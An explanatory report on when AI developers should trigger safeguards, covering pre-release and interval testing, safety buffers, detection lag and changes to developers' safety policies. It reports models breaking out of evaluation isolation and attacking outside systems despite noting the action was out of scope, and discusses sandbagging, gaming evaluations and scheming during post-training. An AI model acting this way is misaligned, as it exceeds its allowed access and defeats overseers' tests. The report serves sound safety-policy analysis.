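# Triggering AI safeguards by continuous testing, leading indicators and forecasts

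## What a safeguard trigger is, and what pre-release tests miss

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have promised stronger protections once a model can do certain dangerous things, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. A safeguard trigger is an observation or prediction that a company has committed in advance to answer with such protections, or at least with a closer assessment. The most familiar trigger is a worrying result from pre-release testing, in which the developer runs a set of dangerous-capability tests once, at a fixed point before release. Researchers have proposed triggers that could fire sooner. A developer could repeat the tests during training, watch a measurement that tends to change before the dangerous ability appears, or act on a forecast that the ability is coming. The disagreement is largely about how much warning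 a safeguard needs and how much each method gives.

### The if-then commitment

The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the promise roughly as follows: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if Y is not ready. X is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed.

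In the primer's worked example, X is the ability to act as a weapons adviser. The person seeking advice has a college education but no relevant expertise, and has perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives that person a substantial chance (the suggested figure is more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y has two parts. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and may store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, only where terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even keep it.

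People who disagree about the danger can accept the same rule, which is part of the approach's appeal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the approach from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that those who expect dangerous abilities soon get a commitment to stop, while those who think the worry is premature take on little burden beyond the tests. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers had published similar policies, nine of which named capability thresholds.

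Testing for X is much harder than defining it. The decisive experiment would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they made a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Researchers can run laboratory studies with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use quick tests that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these tests is probably some way from the threshold. A good result is less informative, because a model can pass the easier tests without being able to help with the real task.

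For this reason the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests leaving a buffer, so that developers apply safeguards when a model seems close to the capability threshold, without waiting until it has clearly passed. The lower level at which they start to act is the alert threshold, and the distance between the two thresholds is the safety buffer. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leading edge, similarly places inexpensive preliminary tests and "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones. Developers often express the buffer as a multiple of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data so that they can compare models trained in different ways. If a developer sets the alert threshold at a quarter of the effective compute at which it expects a model to reach the capability threshold, the buffer is fourfold.

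A model may also score low only because the testers did too little elicitation, which is the work of bringing out its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. A model that looks harmless under one prompt can succeed under another. Tests can overstate ability too, for example when a model passes by recalling similar tasks from its training data.

### Where the test falls in a model's life

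The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in overlapping stages. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it on selected examples and using reinforcement learning to reward good outputs, alternating training with tests until the model meets its specification. Engineers then add filters, tools and the software that lets the model work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The developer's staff may start using the system around this point or earlier. The developer then releases the system to outside users and later upgrades it, for example with further training and new tools.

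The pre-release test comes after most or all of post-training, just before outsiders get access. By then, pretraining is long over and a period of internal use may be over too, but the upgrades are still to come.

The word "checkpoint" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. Engineers use it for a copy of a model saved partway through training, while people discussing policy use it for a point at which somebody has to decide whether to proceed. "Snapshot" is a clearer name for the saved copy, and "pre-release test" for what happens at the decision point. A developer can test many snapshots without having any such decision point.

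Companies keep finished or nearly finished models in-house for varying lengths of time. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the period at months for the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its o1 model secret for ten months. Companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation, largely because of competition, according to the same piece. With a shorter period, a dangerous model spends less time in unannounced use, but the company also has less time to build any safeguard that testing shows is necessary, unless it is willing to hold the model back.

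### Danger before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that pre-release testing is the wrong main focus for powerful AI. METR accepts that such testing works well for cars, children's toys and medical devices, because the main risk falls on the consumer and a defective product that never leaves the factory hurts few people. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public even when a company merely possesses it or uses it in-house. Criminals or hostile states may steal it. Employees may misuse it in secret. The model itself, working as an agent, may pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights off the company's machines. METR prefers to compare powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before deployment.

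Theft is the least reversible of these. If a company takes a model off the market or tells its staff to stop using it, the associated risk mostly ends. But stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist and are still worth stealing.

Companies disclose little about how much they use models internally before testing them, so the evidence is patchy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its staff widely used its Mythos model late in development, with an estimated average productivity gain of fourfold. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that covered Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI, one developer answered that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment, and one reported no formal risk-management requirements for internal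 deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found it unclear whether companies assess their internal systems as they assess released ones. It argues that if they don't, they will tend to discover problems through failures.

A failure of roughly this kind happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with the models' safeguards reduced to measure their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes written reasoning in which one agent noted that the exploit was out of scope and resolved to continue anyway. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training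 while it strengthened security.

The incident supports METR's argument, but it also complicates the obvious remedy of testing earlier, because these models did their damage during testing. A dangerous-capability test cannot trigger the containment that the test itself requires, so that containment has to be in place beforehand, based on a simpler test, a forecast, or caution.

METR recommended more than early testing. It asked developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, to secure weights before building anything more powerful, to monitor internal use and to disclose more. On testing, it asked developers at minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes a process in which models and their safeguards must pass one safety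 review before moving from research to staff use and another before release.

### Growth between tests

Adding more gates would still leave periods between them without testing. A model's abilities rise throughout training and keep rising after release. Bengio and colleagues describe developers continually fine-tuning released systems, so that capabilities accumulate with each round. They also cite an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. That trend compares successive models, so it gives only a sense of scale for changes within a single model. At that rate, the tasks within reach become about 1.8 times as complex in six months and more than three times as complex in a year.

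*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that law has the same weakness, because compliance criteria written for discrete product releases fail to govern systems that keep changing as they are used, modified and integrated with other software.

### The timing condition

Even a well-timed measurement may come too late, because safeguards take time to build. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that people can still "jailbreak" models, using patterns of dialogue that get the models to break their rules, and that no one can guarantee a solution within any particular timeframe. Protecting model weights requires many separate practices, and a weakness in one can undo the others. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next level of safeguards. Work like this plausibly takes months, and some protections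 could take years.

Let the lead time, L, be the time that a developer needs to put a safeguard in place after something has triggered it, and let T be the moment at which a model crosses the capability threshold. The safeguard is ready in time only if

time of trigger ≤ T − L.

A trigger works only if it fires at least one lead time before the crossing. If a security upgrade takes six months and the crossing comes on 1 December, the trigger must fire by 1 June. A test on 15 November that finds the model just short of the threshold may be accurate, but it comes more than five months too late for the upgrade to be finished in time.

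A pre-release test that detects a crossing fires at T or later, so strictly it satisfies the condition only if the safeguard already exists. But protections against misuse by customers are needed only at release, which the developer can delay until they are ready. Delaying release does not help in the same way against theft, where exposure begins as soon as capable weights exist, or against a model's misbehaviour in-house, where exposure begins in training or with the first internal use. METR made much the same distinction in 2023. It said that for a model that could raise the risk of bioweapons, strong information security must be in place before the developer builds the model, while monitoring and usage restrictions need only be in place before deployment. The argument for early triggers is therefore far stronger for security and containment than for filters on a public product.

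OpenAI's Astra model illustrates how short the warning can be. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence, from the preceding several weeks, that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had, because with the right tools and access the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model two days later. A six-month project started at the first of those signs would not have been finished by then, so any safeguards the release depended on must have been quick to build or already under way.

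Triggers that fire earlier risk more false alarms, because they are likely to rest on less evidence. A false alarm is a trigger that fires when the threshold is not near, and a miss is one that fails to fire in time, so a correct but late test result counts as a miss. In 2023, METR was already worried that the young science of evaluation might not produce measures that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms.

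### What speaks for the pre-release test

METR called pre-release testing probably necessary but insufficient by itself. It said it stressed other measures because they were neglected.

The main advantage of a pre-release test is that testers examine the finished model, or something very close to it, so they don't have to guess what the rest of training will add. Snapshots taken during training tend to understate the finished model's capabilities. Testers can also take more care before a release. Serious elicitation needs skilled people with time and resources, and a laboratory study with human participants takes weeks or months. A company can do this once for a major release, but would probably not do it for every snapshot.

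Pre-release tests have an organisational advantage that advocates of continuous testing perhaps undervalue. Somebody has to decide whether to release the model, and a bad result gives them a reason to say no. A worrying result halfway through training may reach people who have no decision scheduled and a strong incentive to let the run finish, unless the company has settled in advance what it must do in response.

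Pre-release checks have changed what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI was judging the model's conduct, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold, so the delay is better evidence for having a pre-release check than for any particular test.

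Reliable testing before release is also getting harder. Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Running the same tests more often would not solve this problem.

### The earlier triggers

Interval testing means running dangerous-capability tests, or versions that take fewer resources, on successive model snapshots and in-house models at set intervals of time or effective compute.

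A leading indicator is a measurement that the developer expects to move before the dangerous capability appears. It might be a component skill, such as the "precursory capabilities" that *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) defines as abilities without which the more dangerous one is impossible. It might also be a capability index, a single score for general ability fitted to results on many benchmarks, like the one that the research institute Epoch AI publishes. An index's slope ratio is its recent rate of improvement divided by its earlier rate, so an index that used to rise 8 points a year and now rises 16 has a ratio of 2. A third possible indicator is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, of the negative logarithm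 of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms.

Acting on a forecast means starting work on the safeguard once a model is predicted to cross the threshold within one lead time, even if no model has yet come close to it in a test.

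## How test intervals and safety buffers are set

A developer that tests at intervals needs a quantity whose growth determines when the next test is due. Calendar time is the obvious choice, but the developer can also use effective compute, progress in post-training, or change in an inexpensive measure of ability. The choice matters because any of these can grow very little while a model's dangerous abilities increase.

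### The choice of clock

Effective compute is the physical computation used in a training run multiplied by an efficiency gain, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. If new methods reach the same ability with a third of the computation, the gain is three. Ability tends to rise with effective compute, and developers know roughly how much computation a run will use before it starts, so they can schedule the tests in advance.

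The efficiency gain is hard to measure, though. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold, compared with an older estimate of threefold. But it measures how fast the computation needed to match an existing ability falls, which may differ from the rate at the frontier. The gain also depends on scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A developer that measures the gain in small experiments and applies it to a huge run could therefore be badly wrong.

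Raw computation is easier to audit but leaves out efficiency. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains make up a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

Post-training probably needs its own test schedule. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage at all, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A developer that scheduled its tests by pretraining progress would have seen almost no reason to test o3. It could instead retest after a set amount of reinforcement learning,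 or after a set number of months of accumulated fine-tuning and new tools. But there is no agreed unit for post-training progress, and Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training computation to estimate a trend. A schedule based only on post-training would also miss improvements in the base model.

Testing on a fixed schedule makes it clear when a test is due, without any measurement. It also accounts for improvements made outside the company. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes that people keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, so a developer may want to treat its test results as valid only for a limited time.

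A fixed interval between tests can become too long because progress is uneven. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that its capability index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. A six-month interval that used to allow 3 points of improvement between tests now allows 7. Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, and a jump can happen entirely between two test dates. The fall in pretraining loss sped up even more. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, three months bring as much improvement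 as 21 months did before.

The remaining option is to schedule tests according to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who run automated benchmarks and measure loss throughout training, then test more thoroughly when a model departs sharply from the pattern of its predecessors. A few have started to build dashboards that show these measurements live. Anthropic applies a similar idea to the speed of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on whether capabilities are improving at twice their earlier rate.

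This is the most direct way to decide when to test again, but it depends on how well the quick measurement tracks capability. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores can barely rise any further. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model that deliberately underperformed would delay its next test, which is one reason the Frontier Model Forum suggests investigating unexpectedly low scores as well as high ones.

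A developer can measure the interval between tests in several ways and test whenever the first limit is reached. This leads to some unnecessary tests, but a dangerous change then goes unnoticed only if none of the measures triggers a test in response to it.

### The size of the buffer

Suppose a developer tests at every k-fold growth in effective compute. In the worst case, one test falls just before the model reaches the alert threshold, and the developer learns nothing alarming. By the next test, the model has used up k-fold of the buffer. If the whole buffer is b-fold, only b/k of growth remains before the capability threshold. The developer must finish the test and put the safeguards in place within that remaining growth. If effective compute grows g-fold a month and the work takes m months, the requirement is

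b ≥ k × g^m.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set tests at every fourfold growth in effective compute and a sixfold buffer. In the worst case, that leaves room for 1.5-fold growth (6/4) after a test. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the rate given in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, then g is about 1.21 and 1.5-fold growth takes about two months. The Frontier Model Forum says that the more demanding tests take from a few days to a couple of weeks when a model is near a threshold, and longer if a result needs investigation. If testing takes two weeks, the developer would have about seven weeks left for the safeguards.

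The developer will usually have more time than in the worst case. If the alert threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two tests, measured on a logarithmic scale, the average time remaining is nearly six months. But a project that needs six months in total would still finish late in slightly more than half of cases.

The growth rate matters at least as much as the test interval. Epoch AI estimates that the physical compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year. Multiplying this by its best guess for efficiency gains implies that effective compute grows fiftyfold a year, though this figure is rough because the efficiency gain depends on scale. At that rate, the worst case for the sixfold buffer shrinks from about two months to just over five weeks. The table shows the buffer the formula requires under different assumptions.

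| Time for testing and safeguards | Test at every doubling, tenfold growth a year | Test at every fourfold growth, tenfold growth a year | Test at every fourfold growth, fiftyfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.9-fold | 5.9-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 6 months | 6.3-fold | 12.6-fold | 28-fold |
| 12 months | 20-fold | 40-fold | 200-fold |

Testing twice as often halves the required buffer, whatever the lead time. This helps less than it seems for safeguards that take a year, because a 20-fold buffer would require the developer to act on models that are still very far from dangerous. Preparing part of the safeguard in advance, which shortens the lead time m, may be more practical.

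### Inside a single training run

Annual growth rates describe how effective compute increases from one model to the next. Within a single training run, effective compute starts at zero and grows much faster in proportion to its size. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three to four months, according to the forum user gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*. In a 90-day run at a constant rate of computation, at the short end of that range, the model has received a quarter of its final computation by about day 22. If the developer tests then and waits for fourfold growth, the next test comes on day 90, when training is over, and the last 67 days go untested. Earlier tests on the same schedule would fall on about days 6 and 1, when there is much less to find.

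The buffer also runs out sooner than the annual rate suggests. Suppose the model will reach the capability threshold on day 90. With a sixfold buffer, it reaches the alert threshold on day 15. If a test took place just before then, the next comes at four times the computation, on day 60, leaving 30 days instead of two months. If the model reaches the capability threshold on day 45 instead, 15 days remain. The developer can gain time by pausing the run, but without a pause, the formula guarantees enough time only if g reflects the speed of the run itself.

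*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes shortening the intervals between tests as a training run goes on. Hillebrandt observes that developers tended to test early in training, or at steady or even lengthening intervals. The checks would instead become more frequent before the new model approaches the performance of the last frontier model, because nobody has experience with models beyond that point. Pretraining loss would be the routine check, since it is quick and inexpensive to measure, with benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests alongside it. Software would stop the run automatically if it found a sudden jump, or if early results suggested that the finished model would go far past the frontier. Hillebrandt also wants developers to try new methods first in runs much smaller than the frontier, so that an unusually large gain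 shows up while the model is still weak.

The proposal is a short forum post without experiments, and some of it needs adjusting. It suggests shortening the intervals exponentially, but this cannot continue indefinitely. If the first test comes on day 12 and each later interval is half the one before, the tests fall on days 12, 18, 21 and so on, ever closer together before day 24. The developer eventually has to set a minimum interval, probably the time the quicker tests take, and keep to it for the rest of the run. Fixed amounts of computation also become outdated quickly. Hillebrandt suggested starting the escalation at 10^22 operations, but if frontier runs grow fivefold a year, that was a roughly 200 times smaller share of a frontier run in December 2026 than in August 2023. It's better to define the starting point relative to the last tested model.

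Loss is also an imperfect guide to when the other tests are needed. Hillebrandt acknowledges that loss improves early in training while useful abilities lag behind, and that some abilities emerge late. A crude score can make gradual improvement look sudden, for instance if it gives no credit for a calculation with most of the steps right. An automatic stop based on such a score would cause false alarms, and running more tests tends to produce more of them.

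### When the tests are imperfect

The calculations so far assume that a test finds whatever ability an AI system has. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests miss some of that ability. It puts all dangerous abilities on one scale of severity, with y_t as the system's true level at time t. Testers have tests for different levels and report the highest level that any test detects. The test sensitivity, r(y), describes how well the tests cover each level y. In this mathematical model, tests for levels above the true one always come out negative, so the reported level can be too low but never too high.

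The probability that the report is no higher than some level x is therefore the probability that every test between x and the true level misses:

P(report ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

If the sensitivity is a constant r, this becomes exp(−r(y_t − x)). Once the system is well above the bottom of the scale, the report falls short of the true level by about 1/r on average, which Bova and colleagues call the bias. The probability that the testers have noticed that the system has crossed a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−r(y_t − y*)). This probability rises from zero as the system moves past the threshold, so detection in this model always comes late, and the average delay is called the lag.

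In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI systems advance one level per time step. One set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other (sensitivity values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the published results). The more sensitive set detects that systems have crossed the threshold after half a step on average. The less sensitive set takes 1.5 steps on average, and in just under a tenth of cases it still hasn't detected the crossing when systems reach level 10.

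Bova and colleagues then suppose that nobody has built good tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity there falls to 0.1. The better set of tests now misses the crossing about a tenth of the time, and the weaker set about 40 percent of the time. Yet the weaker set's average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because the average includes only the crossings it detects. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they detected past crossings could be misled for the same reason. If the threshold is above the level where good testing stops, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

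Lag in detection uses up the safety buffer, as a long test interval does. If a model's effective compute typically grows s-fold after crossing the alert threshold before tests can detect the crossing, the buffer has to be roughly s times larger. With a sixfold buffer and fourfold intervals, a 1.5-fold lag leaves no time in the worst case.

Building the tests late makes this worse, because the developer has to do the same work in less time and, without earlier results, knows less about which levels to concentrate on. Bova and colleagues also simulate a company that invests heavily in tests at first and then cuts back under competition. Its estimates are accurate until its models exceed what the tests can measure, and then the shortfall suddenly widens. The researchers recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers, because spending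 it all on the current level makes the estimates fall steadily further behind, while spending it all on the distant threshold leaves the developer unable to see the trend towards it.

The mathematics is sound, but it rests on strong assumptions. Real tests produce false positives. Dangerous abilities do not fall on a single scale, and a combination of several may be worse than any one of them. Most importantly, nobody knows r. Bova and colleagues considered published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that they could not readily convert the results into sensitivities. Developers can therefore use the model to see in which direction a gap in testing changes the result, but they cannot yet use it to calculate a buffer.

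### Outside assessment of training runs

A company under competitive pressure has reasons to space its tests widely and spend little on them, and outsiders who see only the finished model can't tell whether it did. Apollo Research proposes that third parties assess the whole of post-training. It is concerned less with capability thresholds than with scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding them from its developer. But scheming shows why the spacing of tests matters, because signs of it might appear for only part of a run. If they appeared on day 40 and were gone by day 70, tests on days 22 and 90 would both miss them.

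Apollo Research thinks there is a somewhat more than 50 percent chance that scheming will be detectable during post-training and much harder to detect afterwards. A model that is learning to game its training would at first have to reason about it in writing. Later it might reason about it without writing anything down, because developers often reward shorter reasoning and training would also have punished its clumsier attempts. The estimate is a judgement, because nobody has yet observed a real case from beginning to end.

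The assessment could go to three depths. The outsiders could test snapshots, either by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run or, preferably, by using the snapshots directly, which would let them follow up on what they find. They could also inspect the training material, including the reinforcement learning tasks and rewards and the model's attempts at the tasks. Finally, they could review the developer's record of what went wrong during the run and what the developer did about it. This record matters because a developer that retrains a model whenever its written reasoning looks bad may teach it to write reasoning that only looks more innocent.

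The obvious obstacle is secrecy. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so outsiders could work on the developer's machines, with limits on how much they can take away. Algorithmic ideas are harder to protect, because assessors can't forget the ones they have understood. Apollo Research suggests starting with old training runs, or with the short stretch between two snapshots that behave very differently. It expects little delay to releases, since the work can be done during training. Apollo has an interest in the adoption of such assessments because it plans to offer them, but there is some precedent for the access they require. Cotra describes how Anthropic gave METR deep access in 2026 to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

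## What developers and regulators have required since 2023

Between September 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a numerical schedule for testing models during development. None still follows those numbers. OpenAI and Google now test mainly around releases and completed training runs, and Anthropic's remaining deadlines are for publishing reports. Anthropic's reasons are the best documented because it published an account of where it had broken its own rules.

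### The first schedules

Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company promised to test for the next level of danger "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training", and also every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. It deliberately made the sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold testing interval so that training could continue while staff ran the tests.

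OpenAI chose a shorter interval than Anthropic. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*). In a 90-day run at a constant rate of computation, the last two tests on this schedule fall on days 45 and 90, so the model goes at most 45 days without a test. Under Anthropic's rule, it could go 67 days.

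Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. Google was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design its early tests to raise an alert before a model came within 6x effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the capability threshold. This buffer covered the interval between tests but added no time for building safeguards. In the worst case, a model would already be at the threshold when a test raised the alert, unless Google set its alerts lower than the framework required.

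Anthropic's schedule came with the most detailed response plan. If a model reached the alert threshold before the security measures for the next level were ready, the company would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the capability threshold, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights immediately and consider deleting them. The company also planned to forecast each model's capabilities before training it, but the forecasts would only inform executives and the board, not trigger a pause.

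### Anthropic's first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, and the review is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) logs changes to it. It lists four shortfalls:

- The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Staff replaced the example tasks in the autonomy tests without first amending the policy, which one reading of the text required.
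- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, or taking several attempts and keeping the best.
- In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that the risk from all four was minimal. That is easy to accept for the three days, especially since staff used them to improve elicitation. The buffer is more serious, because the fourfold interval is safe only if the alert comes sixfold early.

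The autonomy tests in Anthropic's first policy show why this was hard to establish. The tasks would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks set off the alert. Anthropic chose the 50 percent mark to create the buffer. But to check that this mark gave a sixfold margin, the company would have needed to know how scores on those tasks rise with effective compute, and how far a model that passes half of them is from surviving on its own in the real world. The review concedes that Anthropic's techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, so staff had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic considered that acceptable while capabilities were improving smoothly with scale. The missing elicitation techniques may have shrunk the real buffer further.

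Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It addressed three of the four shortfalls at least partly by changing the policy. The fourth, the gaps in elicitation, required only better practice.

### Longer intervals

The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Instead of using the buffer, testers would informally estimate how much a model's results might improve with further scaling and research. Anthropic still aspired to a precise buffer but said that the science could not yet support one.

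The trade-off is real, because running a rushed test four times a year instead of two may not help much. But the change lengthened the interval between tests. If effective compute grows tenfold a year from model to model, it quadruples in about seven months, so the six-month limit comes first and the interval doubles from three months to six. At fiftyfold growth a year, effective compute quadruples in just over four months, and the interval grows from three months to four.

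By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had two stages of testing. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in relevant fields, such as coding and science, had improved as much as they would with four times the training computation, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no better measure of post-training progress. Meeting either condition led to comprehensive testing, which staff should ideally finish, with a decision, within about a month.

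Under the same version, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule turned out to matter more than the schedule. Anthropic activated its next level of safeguards in May 2025. In Anthropic (2026), a post explaining the policy's third version, the company says it put the relevant safeguards in place as a precaution when it was unsure whether models had passed a threshold.

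### From test dates to Risk Reports

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Under version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, Anthropic does not have to issue a Risk Report with each new model. Each report describes the situation as of a chosen date, no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all publicly released models, and any in-house models that pose significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these in-house models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

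Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an in-house model poses significantly greater risks, of the two kinds just mentioned, than any model analysed before. It then has 30 days from the finding to publish, but the rule sets no deadline for making the finding, which may come well after staff start using the model.

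Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also argues that if it paused while less careful competitors continued, the world could end up less safe.

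The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4 requires the company to delay development or deployment only in certain competitive situations. One is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases it may still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

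A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic argues that the original text presented its commitments as unconditional, and that Anthropic employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but never about following it only if competitors did the same. The research institute GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. It values the transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

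The critics are right that Anthropic loosened its commitments, and the change in consequences matters more than the change in timing. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause training if a test was positive and no safeguard was ready. Under version 3.4, the same situation usually leads Anthropic to publish an argument about whether the risk is acceptable. In return, outsiders learn more than before, including about some models that Anthropic has never released. But the timing condition still requires an early trigger, and accurately reporting that a safeguard was late does not replace one.

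### OpenAI after the twofold rule

OpenAI replaced its beta framework in April 2025 and dropped the twofold interval. It argued in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that models now improve without major new training runs, so it needed automated tests that it could run more often. The reasoning is sound, but being able to test more often does not commit OpenAI to any particular frequency.

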